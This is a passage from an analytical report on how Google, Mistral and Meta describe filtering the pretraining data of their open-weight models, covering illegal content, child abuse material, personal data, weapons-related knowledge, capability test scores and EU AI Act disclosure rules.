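The summary is the only Gemma 4 document that names pornographic and violent content as a possible target of data filtering. The card's reference to safety "in line with our policies" suggests that Google filtered out some sexual content, since its policies cover sexually explicit material. But neither document states outright that Google removed pornographic or violent content from Gemma 4's data. Google also doesn't define "violent", which could mean graphic pictures, threats or written instructions.

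Google may have taken the cautious wording from a standard text. The *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card*, for one of Google's closed models, has an almost identical sentence, except that the process "involves, on a case-by-case basis", the same kinds of filtering. That wording is slightly stronger, because it implies that Google does such filtering in at least some cases. It also suggests that the filters vary between sources of data. For example, a developer might reasonably filter random web pages for pornography but not a collection of mathematics problems.

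Another possible reason for "may" is that one summary covers all five Gemma 4 models, which differ in ways that affect filtering. Three of the five accept audio. Four use separate, frozen encoders for images or sound, and the data used to train those encoders needs its own screening, as with Muse Glimmer. The 12-billion-parameter model has no such encoders and learned directly from raw images and sound. Google doesn't say in the summary whether the filtering differed between the models.

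Google doesn't mention removing personal data in its answers on data processing, and it left the optional field for other information blank. Elsewhere in the form, it says it trains AI models on user data from its products, "such as user chats with Gemini Apps", subject to its privacy policy and to consent where the law requires it. This statement covers Google's AI models in general, so it doesn't establish that Google trained Gemma 4 on such chats. If Google did, the meaning of "certain personal information" in the card would matter a great deal, because people tell chatbots about their health, families and work.

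### Data from larger Google models

Google has trained some Gemma models by distillation since Gemma 2, so the teacher's data matters, as it does for Muse Glimmer. The 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 models learned from a larger model's probabilities. A remark in *Gemma 2* about distilling "from 27B to 9B" suggests that the 9-billion-parameter model's teacher was the largest Gemma 2 model. If so, the report's filtering claims cover that teacher too.

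Google pretrained every Gemma 3 model by distillation but didn't identify the teacher in its description of the method. It also changed the procedure, sampling 256 possible next words for each position in the text, favouring those to which the teacher gave a high probability, and training the student only on those words. If the draws are independent, a word with a probability of one in 100,000 would appear in only about 0.26% of samples, while "painite", which had a 40% probability in the earlier example, would almost certainly appear. The sampling therefore wouldn't stop the student from learning facts to which the teacher gave a fairly high probability.

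Google doesn't mention distillation in its account of Gemma 4's pretraining. In the EU summary, however, it says it used the Gemini 3 family to generate synthetic data and may also have used internal models. It doesn't say whether this data went into pretraining or post-training, or how it was filtered. The data could pass on knowledge that the Gemini models had learned, and for Gemini 3 Pro, Google says only that it filters harmful content case by case.

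## What has Mistral said about filtering the data for its models?

In the public summaries that the EU AI Act requires, Mistral says it removes illegal content from the training data for Ministral 3, a family of small open-weight models released in December 2025. It lists filters and safety classifiers among its methods but doesn't mention CSAM or personal data in that passage. The model card for the much larger Mistral Large 3, released on the same day, has no statement about filtering.

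### A policy of keeping datasets private

Mistral has released open-weight models since 2023, beginning with Mistral 7B, but it writes on a help page: "We do not disclose the datasets used to train our models." It says this protects its intellectual property and helps maintain the quality of its models. Stanford CRFM's *Mistral Transparency Report* includes what seems to be an older version of the same answer, which begins "We do not communicate on our training datasets".

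Mistral also keeps its "training logic" private, which could include the code for its filters. But a company can describe its filters without publishing its data or code, as Meta did for Llama 3 when it listed the kinds of website it had blocked.

Mistral's early models came with little of the usual documentation. The European Open Source AI Index, which rates how open AI models are, found no real model card for Mistral 7B. According to its entry, which is based on the model's paper and download page, the page where the card should be "just points to a corporate blog post".

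### Mistral Large 3

Mistral AI's model card for Mistral Large 3, *Mistral Large 3 675B Instruct 2512*, doesn't mention the training data, any filtering or harmful output. It describes the components, languages and recommended settings of the model, which has 675 billion parameters and accepts text and images, and includes long code examples for running it. The known limitations it lists are that the model can do worse than specialised models at reasoning and at interpreting images, and that it is hard to deploy.

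The launch post, Mistral AI's *Introducing Mistral 3* (2025), has no statement about filtering either. In it, Mistral announced the release of both the base version of Large 3 and the version trained to follow instructions. Filtering matters most for the base version, which has no refusal training.

The post directs customers to Mistral's "AI Governance Hub" for technical documentation. The hub's page for this model, *Mistral Large 3.0*, provides the documentation as a zip file. A developer who compares models by their cards could easily miss it.

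Other organisations provide little further information. In NVIDIA's *Mistral Large 3 675B Instruct 2512* (2025), all four entries about the training dataset read "Undisclosed". NVIDIA's *Mistral Small 4 119B A6B* has the same entry for how Mistral collected that smaller model's data. As with Muse Glimmer, these entries show only what NVIDIA could report.

### The statement in the Ministral 3 summaries

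The Ministral 3 models have 3, 8 and 14 billion parameters. Mistral's public summaries for the 3- and 8-billion-parameter models contain the same passage, word for word, under "Removal of illegal content". AIAL's *Ministral 3 3B* (2026), a review of the summary for the smallest model, describes that summary as "largely identical" to those for the other Ministral 3 models, so the 14-billion-parameter model's summary probably has the passage too.

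Mistral describes "a multi-layered approach to avoid or remove illegal content from its training data". When it acquires data, it chooses public datasets that are subject to "blacklisting, robots.txt, and automated classification". When it processes the data, it applies "proprietary filters, deduplication, and safety classifiers" to remove any remaining illegal content.

Mistral refers to training data without specifying pretraining. But the summaries also cover the base versions, which have had no post-training, so the claim must apply to pretraining data.

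The table shows what each step could remove.

| Step | When | What it could remove | What it would leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blacklisting | Acquisition | All pages from listed websites | Harmful pages on other websites |
| robots.txt | Acquisition | Pages whose owners ask crawlers to stay away | Any page whose owner allows crawlers |
| Automated classification | Acquisition | Pages that score badly for some property | Unknown, because Mistral doesn't name the property |
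| Proprietary filters | Processing | Unknown | Unknown |
| Deduplication | Processing | Extra copies of the same text or image | One copy of each |
| Safety classifiers | Processing | Documents that score as unsafe | Types of content the classifiers weren't built to detect, and their errors |

Two of the six steps, following robots.txt and deduplication, don't filter for safety. A website's owner uses a robots.txt file to ask crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, not to visit some or all of the site. The request doesn't depend on whether the pages are harmful. If a newspaper bans crawlers and a forum where people trade stolen card numbers allows them, following robots.txt removes the newspaper and keeps the forum. Deduplication removes only extra copies, so one copy of an illegal text would still be in the data.

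The other four steps could remove harmful content, but only blacklisting has a name that makes it reasonably clear how it works. "Automated classification", for example, could mean detecting pornography, identifying a page's language or scoring its writing. Mistral also says that its processing measures are "model-specific and model-agnostic", so it presumably adapts some of them to each model. It doesn't say which ones, and the wording is identical in the two summaries, so they don't indicate any difference between the models.

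Others seem to have done most of the screening at the acquisition stage. Mistral says it chooses datasets that have had such screening, and it doesn't claim to have done the screening itself. The only dataset it names is Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages.

That part of the passage also covers only public datasets. Mistral used pages from its own crawlers, datasets from other companies, data from users and synthetic data as well. It says elsewhere in the summaries that its crawlers respect robots.txt and that its suppliers' datasets are "curated using industry-standards", but neither statement is specifically about illegal content, so for all of these sources the claim to have removed it depends on the filters and classifiers that Mistral applied during processing.

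### From "illegal and harmful" to "illegal"

Mistral says that the screening of public datasets is meant to exclude "illegal and harmful content", but that its own processing removes "residual illegal content", which is a narrower category. For example, pornography made by consenting adults is generally legal in the EU, although many developers treat it as harmful. Mistral's description of its own filters doesn't imply that they would remove such material if it got past the screening of a public dataset.

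The form probably explains the change, since Mistral was answering under a heading about the removal of illegal content. Mistral's filters may well remove more than the company claims, because a classifier usually can't tell whether something is legal. For example, a nude photograph can be legal if the person in it agreed to its publication, but illegal if a former partner posted it without consent. A classifier may not be able to distinguish the two, so a filter that removes one will tend to remove the other.

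Mistral doesn't specify which country's laws it applies. Holocaust denial, for example, is a crime in France and Germany but not in the United States.

For Gemma 4, Google named pornographic and violent content, but wrote only that its processing "may involve" filtering such material out. Mistral makes a firmer claim, that it "applies" its measures, but doesn't name any kind of content. Neither company says how much it removed.

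### When Mistral wrote the summaries

Both summaries give 31 July 2025 as the date of their last update, but 2 December 2025 as the date the models reached the EU market. AIAL dates the last update of the smallest model's summary to 31 July 2026, so the update year printed in both is probably a mistake. If so, Mistral updated the summaries almost eight months after it released the models.

If the printed date is right, Mistral described its data processing four months before the release and could still have changed its methods. The wording doesn't show whether it did, because Mistral writes in the present tense that it "implements" its approach. That describes the company's general practice, not what it did for a particular model.

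AIAL also lists public summaries for Mistral Large 3 and Mistral Small 4, so Mistral has published something about Large 3's data outside the model card. The passage in the Ministral 3 summaries isn't evidence of how Mistral filtered the data for Large 3 or Small 4. AIAL couldn't find summaries for two of Mistral's coding models, Devstral Small and Devstral 2.

### Data from earlier Mistral models

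The two Ministral 3 summaries list Mistral Small 3.1, a March 2025 model, under "Model dependencies". Mistral doesn't explain the dependency there. It could have built the Ministral models from Small 3.1's parameters or trained them on its outputs. Either way, the filtering of Small 3.1's data matters for the Ministral models too, just as the filtering of Muse Spark's data matters for Muse Glimmer. AIAL's register has no summary for Small 3.1.

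Mistral also used synthetic data from Small 3.1, Mistral Medium 3 and internal models that it doesn't name. It obtained more from other companies, but doesn't identify the models that produced it. The filters and safety classifiers may have screened all this material, since it is part of the training data. But a filter for illegal content would be unlikely to remove a machine-written explanation that is dangerous but lawful.

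### Child sexual abuse material

CSAM is illegal throughout the EU, so Mistral's claim about "illegal content" should cover it. But Mistral doesn't name CSAM or mention hash matching in the summaries. The omission matters because Mistral trained the Ministral 3 models on images as well as text. It reports using between 1 million and 1 billion images.

In a company-wide pledge, *Child abuse prevention*, Mistral says it is committed to "detecting and removing" child sexual abuse material (CSAM) from its training data and to reporting confirmed cases to the authorities. It made the pledge as part of an effort with the child-safety organisation Thorn, the group All Tech Is Human and other AI companies.

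Besides pictures and videos, the pledge covers "child sexual exploitation material", which Mistral defines to include grooming messages and text that promotes sexual interest in children. Mistral would need word lists, classifiers or human reviewers to find such text.

The pledge has no date, and Mistral says it "will work towards implementing" its principles. The page still contains a placeholder where a reference to Thorn's material should be, which suggests that Mistral adapted a shared text. Google's statement in the Gemma 4 card that CSAM filtering "was applied" is better evidence, because it describes work already done on the data for those models.

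One of Mistral's promises is to include a child safety section in its model cards, but the card for Mistral Large 3 doesn't have one. The pledge is therefore not a reliable guide to what Mistral discloses about a model, though Mistral may still have screened the images for Large 3.

### Personal data

Mistral doesn't mention removing personal data in its answer about illegal content. Some personal data, such as leaked medical records, is on the web unlawfully, and the filters might target it for that reason. A private person's home address on an ordinary web page would be harder to classify as illegal.

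According to ConductAtlas, a site that analyses companies' terms and policies, Mistral's web data and outside datasets may contain personal data about people who have never used its products and did not consent to the use of their data.

Mistral also trained the Ministral 3 models on user data. In the summaries, it says this data came from its other products and services, "subject to user opt-out from training and strict privacy safeguards". It doesn't describe the safeguards, which could include deleting names and phone numbers before training, or could only limit which employees can see the data.

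An opt-out protects users but not the people they write about. If a user who hasn't opted out asks a chatbot to help with a letter about her brother's illness, her brother has no say in whether his diagnosis becomes training data, and only filtering would protect him.

The version of Mistral's terms of service that Stanford CRFM quotes also contains an exception that could work against safety filtering. It lets Mistral train its models on user data that its automated moderation has flagged, in order to improve its products and enforce its rules. Mistral may want this data to train classifiers that detect abuse, since they need examples of it, but the quoted terms don't limit the exception to classifiers.

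### Mistral Large 4

On 6 October 2026, Mistral released a preview of Mistral Large 4, a model with about 1 trillion parameters. Franzen (2026) reported in *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model* that Mistral would publish the weights on 27 October, after about three weeks of testing with developers, cybersecurity leaders and government authorities. The weights came out on 29 October, according to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*.

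Mistral AI says in its release post, *Mistral Large 4 (Le Chonk) is now open weight*, that "safety has improved alongside capability", citing the model's refusal of 96.6% of malicious requests about cyberattacks, up from about 95% for the preview. Mistral gave the model three more weeks of reinforcement learning, a form of post-training, between the two versions. The improvement therefore concerns how the model answers and isn't evidence about the pretraining data.

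Mistral also advertises the model's skill at finding, reproducing and repairing software vulnerabilities. Reproducing a vulnerability requires knowing a good deal about how attacks work, so Mistral has a commercial reason to leave that knowledge in the data and rely on refusals. According to news.at, Mistral acknowledges that the model could make real attacks easier and says it adjusted the safeguards accordingly. The licence lets people train the model further, which could remove the refusals.

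Mistral says in the same post that it trained Large 4 from scratch on European infrastructure, "with clear lineage from inception to release". This describes where the model came from and doesn't cover data filtering, though a customer might take it as an assurance about the data. Mistral AI's technical documentation, *Mistral Large 4* (2026), gives the model's size and prices but no information about training data. On 2 December 2026, AIAL's register had no entry for Large 4, either among the models with public summaries or among those whose summaries AIAL couldn't find.

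## Does any of the three claim to have removed weapons-related knowledge?

Meta comes closest to claiming that it removed weapons-related knowledge. When it launched Muse Spark as a closed model in April 2026, it credited "pretraining data filtering" with helping the model refuse requests about biological and chemical weapons. Meta didn't describe what the filter removed, and it doesn't repeat the claim in its model card for the open-weight Muse Glimmer. Google makes no weapons-specific claim in its Gemma reports and model cards, and Mistral makes none in its Ministral 3 summaries or its card for Mistral Large 3.

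### What a weapons-specific claim has to contain

A claim is weapons-specific if the developer says it removed knowledge useful for weapons from the pretraining data. "We removed documents on nerve agent synthesis before pretraining" would qualify. "We filtered the data for harmful content" wouldn't, because the developer might have meant only pornography and abuse. "The model refuses questions about nerve agents" wouldn't either, because a model can refuse to share information it learned in pretraining.

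In August 2025, OpenAI made a claim that passes this test when it released its two open-weight gpt-oss models. In the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card*, OpenAI (2025) says it filtered harmful content out of the pretraining data, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge", by reusing the CBRN filters it had built for GPT-4o, an earlier closed model. This one-sentence statement specifies what OpenAI was trying to remove, but it doesn't give error rates or the amount of data removed, so it doesn't show that the filters worked.

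The test concerns only what a developer has claimed, so failing it doesn't show that a developer has no weapons filter.

### The closest wording for Llama, Gemma and Mistral

For Llama 3, Meta said it blocked websites likely to contain "unsafe content" and domains that ranked as harmful under its own safety standards. The same list includes personal data and adult content but not weapons. The standards may still cover weapons, since almost any company's do. Meta's rules for Facebook and Instagram, for instance, restrict instructions for making explosives, and a website devoted to such instructions would probably rank as harmful. But the filters worked on whole websites, so even then they would have removed bomb-making sites and left the virology in scientific journals.

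Google probably doesn't claim to have removed weapons-related knowledge from Gemma 4's training data. The closest phrase it uses is "dangerous content", one of five kinds of output that its policies aim to prevent. Google says it prepared the input data with these risks in mind, which could mean that it removed dangerous instructions, including instructions for making weapons, but the only removal it specifies there is of personal and other sensitive data.

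Google's EU summary for Gemma 4 adds the word "violent" in a sentence about what its filtering "may involve". Even without the "may", "violent" would be a poor description of weapons knowledge. A synthesis route for a nerve agent reads like any other chemistry, so a classifier trained on threats and gory pictures would let it through.

Mistral claims that its own filters remove illegal content, and some weapons instructions are illegal. The EU's 2021 regulation on terrorist content online, for example, covers instructions for making explosives or hazardous substances for use in terrorist offences, so a filter for illegal content could remove a terrorist manual. But the regulation exempts material published for education or research. A paper on how a virus becomes more transmissible would normally be lawful, so Mistral's claim wouldn't cover it. Mistral says the screening of public datasets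 also excludes "harmful" content, a term broad enough to include such a paper, but it doesn't define the term.

### Meta's statement about Muse Spark

Meta reports in its launch post, *Introducing Muse Spark* (8 April 2026), that the model strongly refuses requests in high-risk areas "such as biological and chemical weapons". It says this behaviour was "enabled by pretraining data filtering, safety-focused post-training, and system-level guardrails". System-level guardrails are safeguards outside the model, such as a separate classifier that blocks dangerous requests.

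In this statement, Meta clearly places the filtering in pretraining, but it mentions weapons only as the subject of the refusals and doesn't say what the filter removed. It seems more likely that Meta removed text about biological and chemical weapons, since a filter for pornography or home addresses would do little to make a model refuse questions about pathogens. But Meta may have used a general filter for harmful content, as it had for Llama 3, and listed everything that might have contributed to the refusals.

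Crediting a filter with refusals is slightly odd, because filtering mainly affects what a model knows. Still, a model trained on fewer forum threads in which people answer such requests may be less likely to answer them, and a model without the details may decline or reply vaguely. Meta doesn't explain how its filter would lead to refusals, or separate the filter's effect from those of the other two measures.

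Meta's refusal figures don't separate the effect of pretraining filtering from that of other safeguards either. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* gives a refusal rate of 98.0% on BioTIER, a set of 501 prompts about dangerous biology, and 99.4% on Meta's own prompts about chemical agents. Both rates are for Meta AI, the company's assistant, which combines Muse Spark with guardrails. A model trained on unfiltered data might refuse as often in the same system.

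The launch post refers readers to that report, dated 28 April 2026, for full results. In the section on chemical and biological safeguards, which is meant to justify the model's release, Meta lists refusals, resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusals), ways of deterring persistent misuse, and monitoring of users' behaviour over time. The section doesn't mention the data filter that Meta had mentioned 20 days earlier. This doesn't contradict the launch post, because Meta says it is withholding the full set of safeguards to avoid weakening them.

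The summaries of two later Meta reports have the same omission. The *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* (June 2026) covers a version that coordinates several copies of the model on a hard problem. The *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (July 2026) covers an updated model that outside developers could use. Both summaries name the same kinds of safeguard as the April report and give the same reason for withholding the rest.

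Meta also rated Muse Spark "high risk" for chemical and biological misuse before safeguards. Where refusals would have distorted the tests, the company used a "helpful-only" version of the model, which hadn't undergone alignment training (the part of post-training that teaches safe behaviour). Meta doesn't mention a version pretrained on unfiltered data, and making one would have meant repeating the most expensive stage of training, so the model that earned the "high" rating was probably pretrained on the filtered data. If the filter did target weapons knowledge, enough remained to worry Meta. The filter may have been narrow or missed a lot. It may also have lowered the model's abilities from an even higher level, but Meta publishes no comparison that would show this.

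The table compares the closest statements with OpenAI's.

| Statement | Does it name weapons-related knowledge as the target? | Does it place the removal in pretraining data? |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 technical report | No: "unsafe content" and harmful domains | Yes |
| Gemma 4 technical report | No: "dangerous content" is a category of output | Unclear: "input data" |
| Gemma 4 EU summary | No: "violent" content | Unclear: the processing "may involve" filtering |
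| Ministral 3 EU summaries | No: "illegal" content | Yes, by implication |
| Muse Spark launch post | No: weapons are the subject of the refusals | Yes |
| gpt-oss model card | Yes | Yes |

### Does the statement cover Meta's open-weight models?

Meta made the statement about Muse Spark, which was available only through Meta's own services at the time. Meta doesn't extend the statement to Muse Glimmer in that model's card.

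Some effect of the filter could still have passed from Muse Spark to Muse Glimmer 30B. *Muse Glimmer 30B* (Abtahizadeh, Aghamelu and colleagues, 2026), Meta's technical report, attributes the model's performance to "targeted distillation from Muse Spark". According to DataNorth's *Meta releases Muse Glimmer*, a secondary account, this began in pretraining with "logit distillation", which trains Glimmer to match Muse Spark's output probabilities. A weapons filter on Muse Spark's data would have given Glimmer partial protection at most, because Muse Spark's test scores show that it still learned a great deal of biology and chemistry.

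The question became more pressing on 15 October 2026, when Meta released the weights of a much larger model. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) reports 816 billion parameters, of which 42 billion are active at a time. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) identifies the model as version 1.2 of Muse Spark. Meta describes version 1.1 as built on the original model. If version 1.2 is too, it probably retains whatever effect the original model's filter had.

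Of the three measures Meta credited in April, the filter would matter most for this release because it is the hardest for a user to undo. PyTorch announced support for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on the model, which helps both legitimate developers and anyone who wants to remove its refusals.

Mint's *Meta wants to challenge China's AI dominance* (2026) reports that Meta gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training because people can modify open-weight models, and that the model met the company's release criteria. Extra training changes the model's behaviour, and the article doesn't mention the pretraining data.

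Meta's safety assessment of the original Muse Spark can't show whether weapons-related knowledge was removed either. Meta left malicious fine-tuning out of the assessment because it assumed that users wouldn't have the weights. OpenAI, by contrast, fine-tuned the larger gpt-oss model for biology to estimate what an attacker could achieve. Under its policy on catastrophic risks, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, Meta should update a model's safety report when a closed model becomes open. Meta could use one sentence of that update to state whether the pretraining filter targeted weapons knowledge.

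### What more specific disclosures look like

Anthropic, which makes the closed Claude models, has described an experiment in which it used a classifier to find and remove potentially harmful CBRN information from pretraining data, then pretrained models from scratch on the rest. On a test of harmful knowledge, filtering reduced the model's advantage over random guessing by about a third, without a significant loss of useful abilities. The experiment doesn't show which filters Anthropic applies to its commercial models.

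O'Brien and colleagues give much more detail in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch and varied how strictly they filtered out text related to biological threats. The strict filter removed all text flagged by a list of technical terms, which was 9.36% of one part of the data. The milder filter used a classifier to keep almost half of the flagged text.

They then compared the filtered models with one trained on unfiltered data. On a multiple-choice test of knowledge related to biological weapons, with the easily guessed questions removed, the unfiltered model scored about 43% and the strictly filtered one about 35%. Random guessing would give 25%. In a second version of the test, in which the model doesn't see the answer options together, the unfiltered model scored about 36% and the strictly filtered one about 24%, which is no better than guessing.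 Both models averaged about 56% on four general tests.

The effect also lasted when O'Brien and colleagues tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning on up to 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, over as many as 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times better than models protected only by existing post-training methods.

The study is a limited guide to commercial models because its models are small by current standards and its test questions are stand-ins for truly dangerous knowledge. A larger model might also infer the missing facts from the general biology left in its training data. Even so, the paper shows what the researchers removed, what they lost by removing it and how much effort it takes to undo the removal.

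Reflection, the developer of Beam, states that it is leaving detection of individual harms to future training runs, so Beam probably has no weapons filter. The documents for Gemma, Glimmer and Ministral 3 don't contain enough detail to support even that inference.

### What the developers report about weapons instead

Meta and Google have mostly addressed weapons risks by testing finished models. These tests measure how much a model knows or how much it would help someone, and developers use the results to decide whether the model is safe to release.

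For Llama 3, Meta ran an uplift study, which measures how much better people do at a task with a model than without it. Teams of two had six hours to write a plan for a fictitious biological or chemical attack. Some teams had no formal training in the relevant fields and others had moderate skill. The control teams could use the internet, while the others also had Llama 3 with search, code execution and hundreds of preloaded scientific papers. Experts scored the plans for scientific accuracy, detail, avoidance of detection and chance of success.

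Meta's team found no significant uplift overall, for either model size or for either type of weapon, and concluded that releasing the models carried a low risk. However, the study is a poor test of pretraining data because both groups could look up facts online and the model could read them in the papers it was given, so a thorough weapons filter might have made almost no difference to the plans. A small study can also miss a real effect.

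Google tested Gemma 3's knowledge of biological, radiological and nuclear risks with its own multiple-choice questions, and its knowledge of chemical hazards with questions from outside researchers. The Gemma team reports that the models' knowledge in these areas was "low" but gives no scores. In its launch post, Google said it tested for this kind of misuse because of Gemma 3's improved performance in science.

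Some of the numbers for Gemma 4 come from Meta, a competitor. Meta's model card for Glimmer, a copy of which Unsloth hosts, has a table comparing Glimmer with the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 and the original Muse Spark.

| Test | What it measures | Muse Spark | Muse Glimmer | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Bio | Background knowledge relevant to biological weapons | 88.4% | 86.5% | 85.9% |
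| WMDP-Chem | Background knowledge relevant to chemical weapons | 85.6% | 75.2% | 80.5% |
| VCT | Solving practical problems in virology experiments | 49.7% | 37.0% | 43.5% |
| HPCT | Practical knowledge of dangerous human pathogens | 55.7% | 52.3% | 54.0% |
| MBCT | Solving practical problems in molecular biology | 54.4% | 41.5% | 50.6% |
| ProtocolQA | Finding errors in laboratory protocols | 87.3% | 80.2% | 75.8% |

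WMDP stands for "Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy". Meta mentions one group of experts who scored about 60% on a subset of WMDP questions, well below all three models. Gemma 4's results show that Google's newest open-weight model has a good deal of the scientific knowledge that such tests cover. They don't disprove Google's claim that Gemma 3's knowledge was low, because the models and the questions both differ.

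Meta went further with Muse Spark, working with the consultancy Faculty to write 44 tasks based on the practical obstacles that would otherwise stop an attacker. Experts wrote a scoring guide for each task, and Meta counted an answer as "possibly enabling" if it earned at least half the points. The helpful-only version of Muse Spark reached that level on 10 of 15 chemical tasks, 8 of 16 biological tasks and 12 of 13 tasks about planning and carrying out an attack. One of the open-weight models that Meta tested for comparison did about as well, with 8, 9 and 12.

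Meta based its "high risk" rating on these results and the knowledge tests. The rating means that, without safeguards, the model could substantially contribute to a scenario such as a small group of low-skilled people succeeding at complex chemical or biological work. Meta rated the risk with safeguards "moderate or lower" and released the model in its assistant.

Glimmer received "moderate or lower" for chemical and biological risks. In the card that Unsloth hosts, Meta says its framework didn't strictly require the assessment because Glimmer is generally less capable than Muse Spark. Meta ran the knowledge tests and the attack tasks anyway. It reports scores for the knowledge tests but only the overall rating for the attack tasks.

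Mistral's closest equivalent is the refusal rate it gives for Mistral Large 4, which measures behaviour in a different field, cyberattacks.

### Why low scores and ratings aren't evidence of filtering

A model can know little about weapons because it is small, because its training data contained little science, or because its developer filtered that science out. A low test score doesn't show which of these is the cause. O'Brien and colleagues' control model, which was trained on unfiltered data, scored about 43% on a subset of the test questions, half of what Glimmer scored on the full set. Someone who saw only the 43% might conclude that the control model's data had been filtered.

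To show that a filter worked, a developer has to compare two models that differ only in the filter. O'Brien and colleagues did this, but none of the tests described above for Llama 3, Gemma 3, Muse Spark or Glimmer includes such a comparison.

Ratings reflect the training data less directly than scores do, because they also depend on which other models are available. Meta justifies Glimmer's rating partly by arguing that larger open-weight models are more capable, so Glimmer is "unlikely to materially enable new threats upon release". The same weights can therefore look safer once a stronger model appears.

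The scores also give little reason to think that Glimmer's lower rating reflects missing knowledge. It scored only 1.9 points below Muse Spark on WMDP-Bio, while the gaps on practical problems in virology and molecular biology were about 13 points each. This is roughly the pattern to expect if Glimmer had learned most of the same facts but was worse at applying them, as smaller models often are.

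High scores are somewhat more informative. If a developer had removed most of the text behind the WMDP questions, a score of 86% would be surprising. The training data for Glimmer and Gemma 4 therefore probably wasn't filtered as broadly as O'Brien and colleagues' data. A narrower filter is still possible, because the WMDP questions omit the most dangerous details by design. A developer could remove detailed weapons protocols, keep the surrounding biology and see no change in the score.

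### Possible reasons for the silence

None of the three developers has explained why it doesn't claim to have removed weapons-related knowledge. Their documents support some of the likely reasons, although usually in connection with a different decision.

A weapons filter might damage a model's knowledge of legitimate science. Meta gave a similar reason for filtering Llama 2 lightly, but it was discussing hateful and toxic text, so applying the argument to weapons is conjecture. It is reasonable because developers want models that are good at biology and medicine. Meta, for instance, worked with more than 1,000 physicians to improve Muse Spark's training data on health. *Deep Ignorance* weakens the argument, since its filtering hardly affected general ability, but an average score for general ability would hide small losses in biology, which might matter to a company selling a science assistant.

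Developers may also think that their smaller models aren't dangerous enough to need such a filter. Meta documents the low rating for Glimmer, and Google reported low CBRN knowledge for Gemma 3. Neither company gives this as a reason for its filtering decisions, so the link is again conjecture. Timing also weakens the explanation, because a developer has to choose the pretraining data before it can test the finished model, although it can guess the results from earlier models. The explanation also doesn't fit Muse Spark Open, whose predecessors Meta rated "high risk" before safeguards.

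Reliance on post-training is better documented. All the training measures in Glimmer's card shape behaviour, and Meta said it was leaving safety to later training for Llama 2. These disclosures show what the developers chose to emphasise, but they don't rule out filtering of the pretraining data. For Muse Spark, Meta credited both data filtering and post-training.

Meta and Mistral also acknowledge keeping some information secret. Meta says it withholds details of Muse Spark's chemical and biological safeguards to protect them, and its framework allows it to remove trade secrets from safety reports. Mistral keeps its datasets private by policy. An attacker could use a list of the terms or documents that a filter removes to work out what to look for, but the filter's general target is much less sensitive. Anyone would guess that a weapons filter covers nerve agents and dangerous pathogens,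 and OpenAI named the target of its filters without describing how they work. Secrecy therefore explains the lack of thresholds and word lists better than it explains the lack of any statement that weapons-related material was filtered.

The remaining possibility is that a developer had no weapons-specific filter. This would be the simplest explanation for the silence, but no document from the three companies confirms it. It is least likely for Muse Spark, because of the launch post. Glimmer's high biology score and list of mitigations are slight evidence for it, but both would also be expected if Meta had used a narrow filter and left it out of a short model card. Gemma 4's biology score is evidence only against a broad filter. The published wording on Mistral's models is compatible with either having a weapons-specific filter or not having one.

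## What must the developers disclose, and how have reviewers graded them?

EU law requires Meta, Google and Mistral to publish a general description of how they keep illegal content out of their training data. The law doesn't require them to tell the public whether they remove lawful information that could help someone build a weapon. The AI Accountability Lab (AIAL), a research group at Trinity College Dublin, has graded their summaries between C+ and D+. Gemma 4 and the smallest Ministral 3 model scored lowest on where the data came from and much higher on data processing.

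### What the public summary has to contain

Article 53(1)(d) of the EU AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose AI model, including free and open-source models, to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content used to train it. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (July 2025) contains the form for these summaries. The form has three parts, covering general information about the model, its data sources and how the data was processed. The Commission mainly wanted to help people exercise legal rights, such as copyright and data protection, and it wanted summaries to be comprehensive without being "technically detailed".

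Safety filtering falls under section 3.2, "Removal of illegal content", which has a single box for a "general description of measures taken". The Commission gives blacklists, keywords and classifiers as examples. Two sentences would probably satisfy the instructions, because the Commission doesn't ask for the amount of data removed, a threshold or an error rate, and it tells providers that they needn't reveal specific details of their internal practices or trade secrets.

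The section concerns content that is illegal under EU law. The Commission names three kinds: child sexual abuse material, terrorist content, and the unauthorised use of material protected by intellectual property rights. The third covers pirated books, which probably explains why Mistral lists robots.txt among its measures against illegal content and why Google's answer here nearly repeats its answer about copyright. Mistral's "blacklisting" and "automated classification" resemble the Commission's examples, so Mistral may have taken some of its wording from the form.

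Section 3.2 doesn't cover lawful science, even if it could be useful for weapons. If a developer deleted 200,000 published papers on how viruses become more transmissible, it wouldn't have to mention the deletion there, because the papers are legal. It could do so in section 3.3, an optional box for other information about data processing, but the Commission intends that box for matters relevant to people's rights under EU law. The developer could therefore complete the whole form correctly without disclosing its weapons filter.

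For this reason, the lack of any weapons-specific claim in Google's and Mistral's summaries is very weak evidence about what they filtered. Developers can make such claims elsewhere. OpenAI stated in the gpt-oss model card that it had filtered out hazardous biosecurity knowledge, yet AIAL lists gpt-oss among the models for which it couldn't find a public summary.

The summary also covers every stage of training together, from pretraining to fine-tuning, so a provider can follow the instructions by writing that it filters "training data" without saying which stage.

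### Which releases need a summary, and when

Since 2 August 2025, providers have had to publish the summary by the day a model reaches the EU market. The European Commission gives them until 2 August 2027 to do so for models that were already on the market by that date in 2025. It has been able to enforce the rules since 2 August 2026.

| When the model reached the EU market | Summary due | Llama and Muse | Gemma | Mistral |
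|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2 August 2025 | 2 August 2027 | Llama 2, Llama 3, possibly Llama 4 | Gemma 1, Gemma 2, most of Gemma 3 | Mistral 7B, Mistral Small 3.1 |
| From 2 August 2025 | On release | Muse Glimmer, Muse Spark Open | Gemma 4 | Ministral 3, Mistral Large 3, Mistral Small 4, Mistral Large 4 |

It is uncertain whether the EU's disclosure rules apply to Llama 4. Meta's licence does not grant people and companies based in the EU the right to use its multimodal models, so Meta could argue that it never placed them on the EU market.

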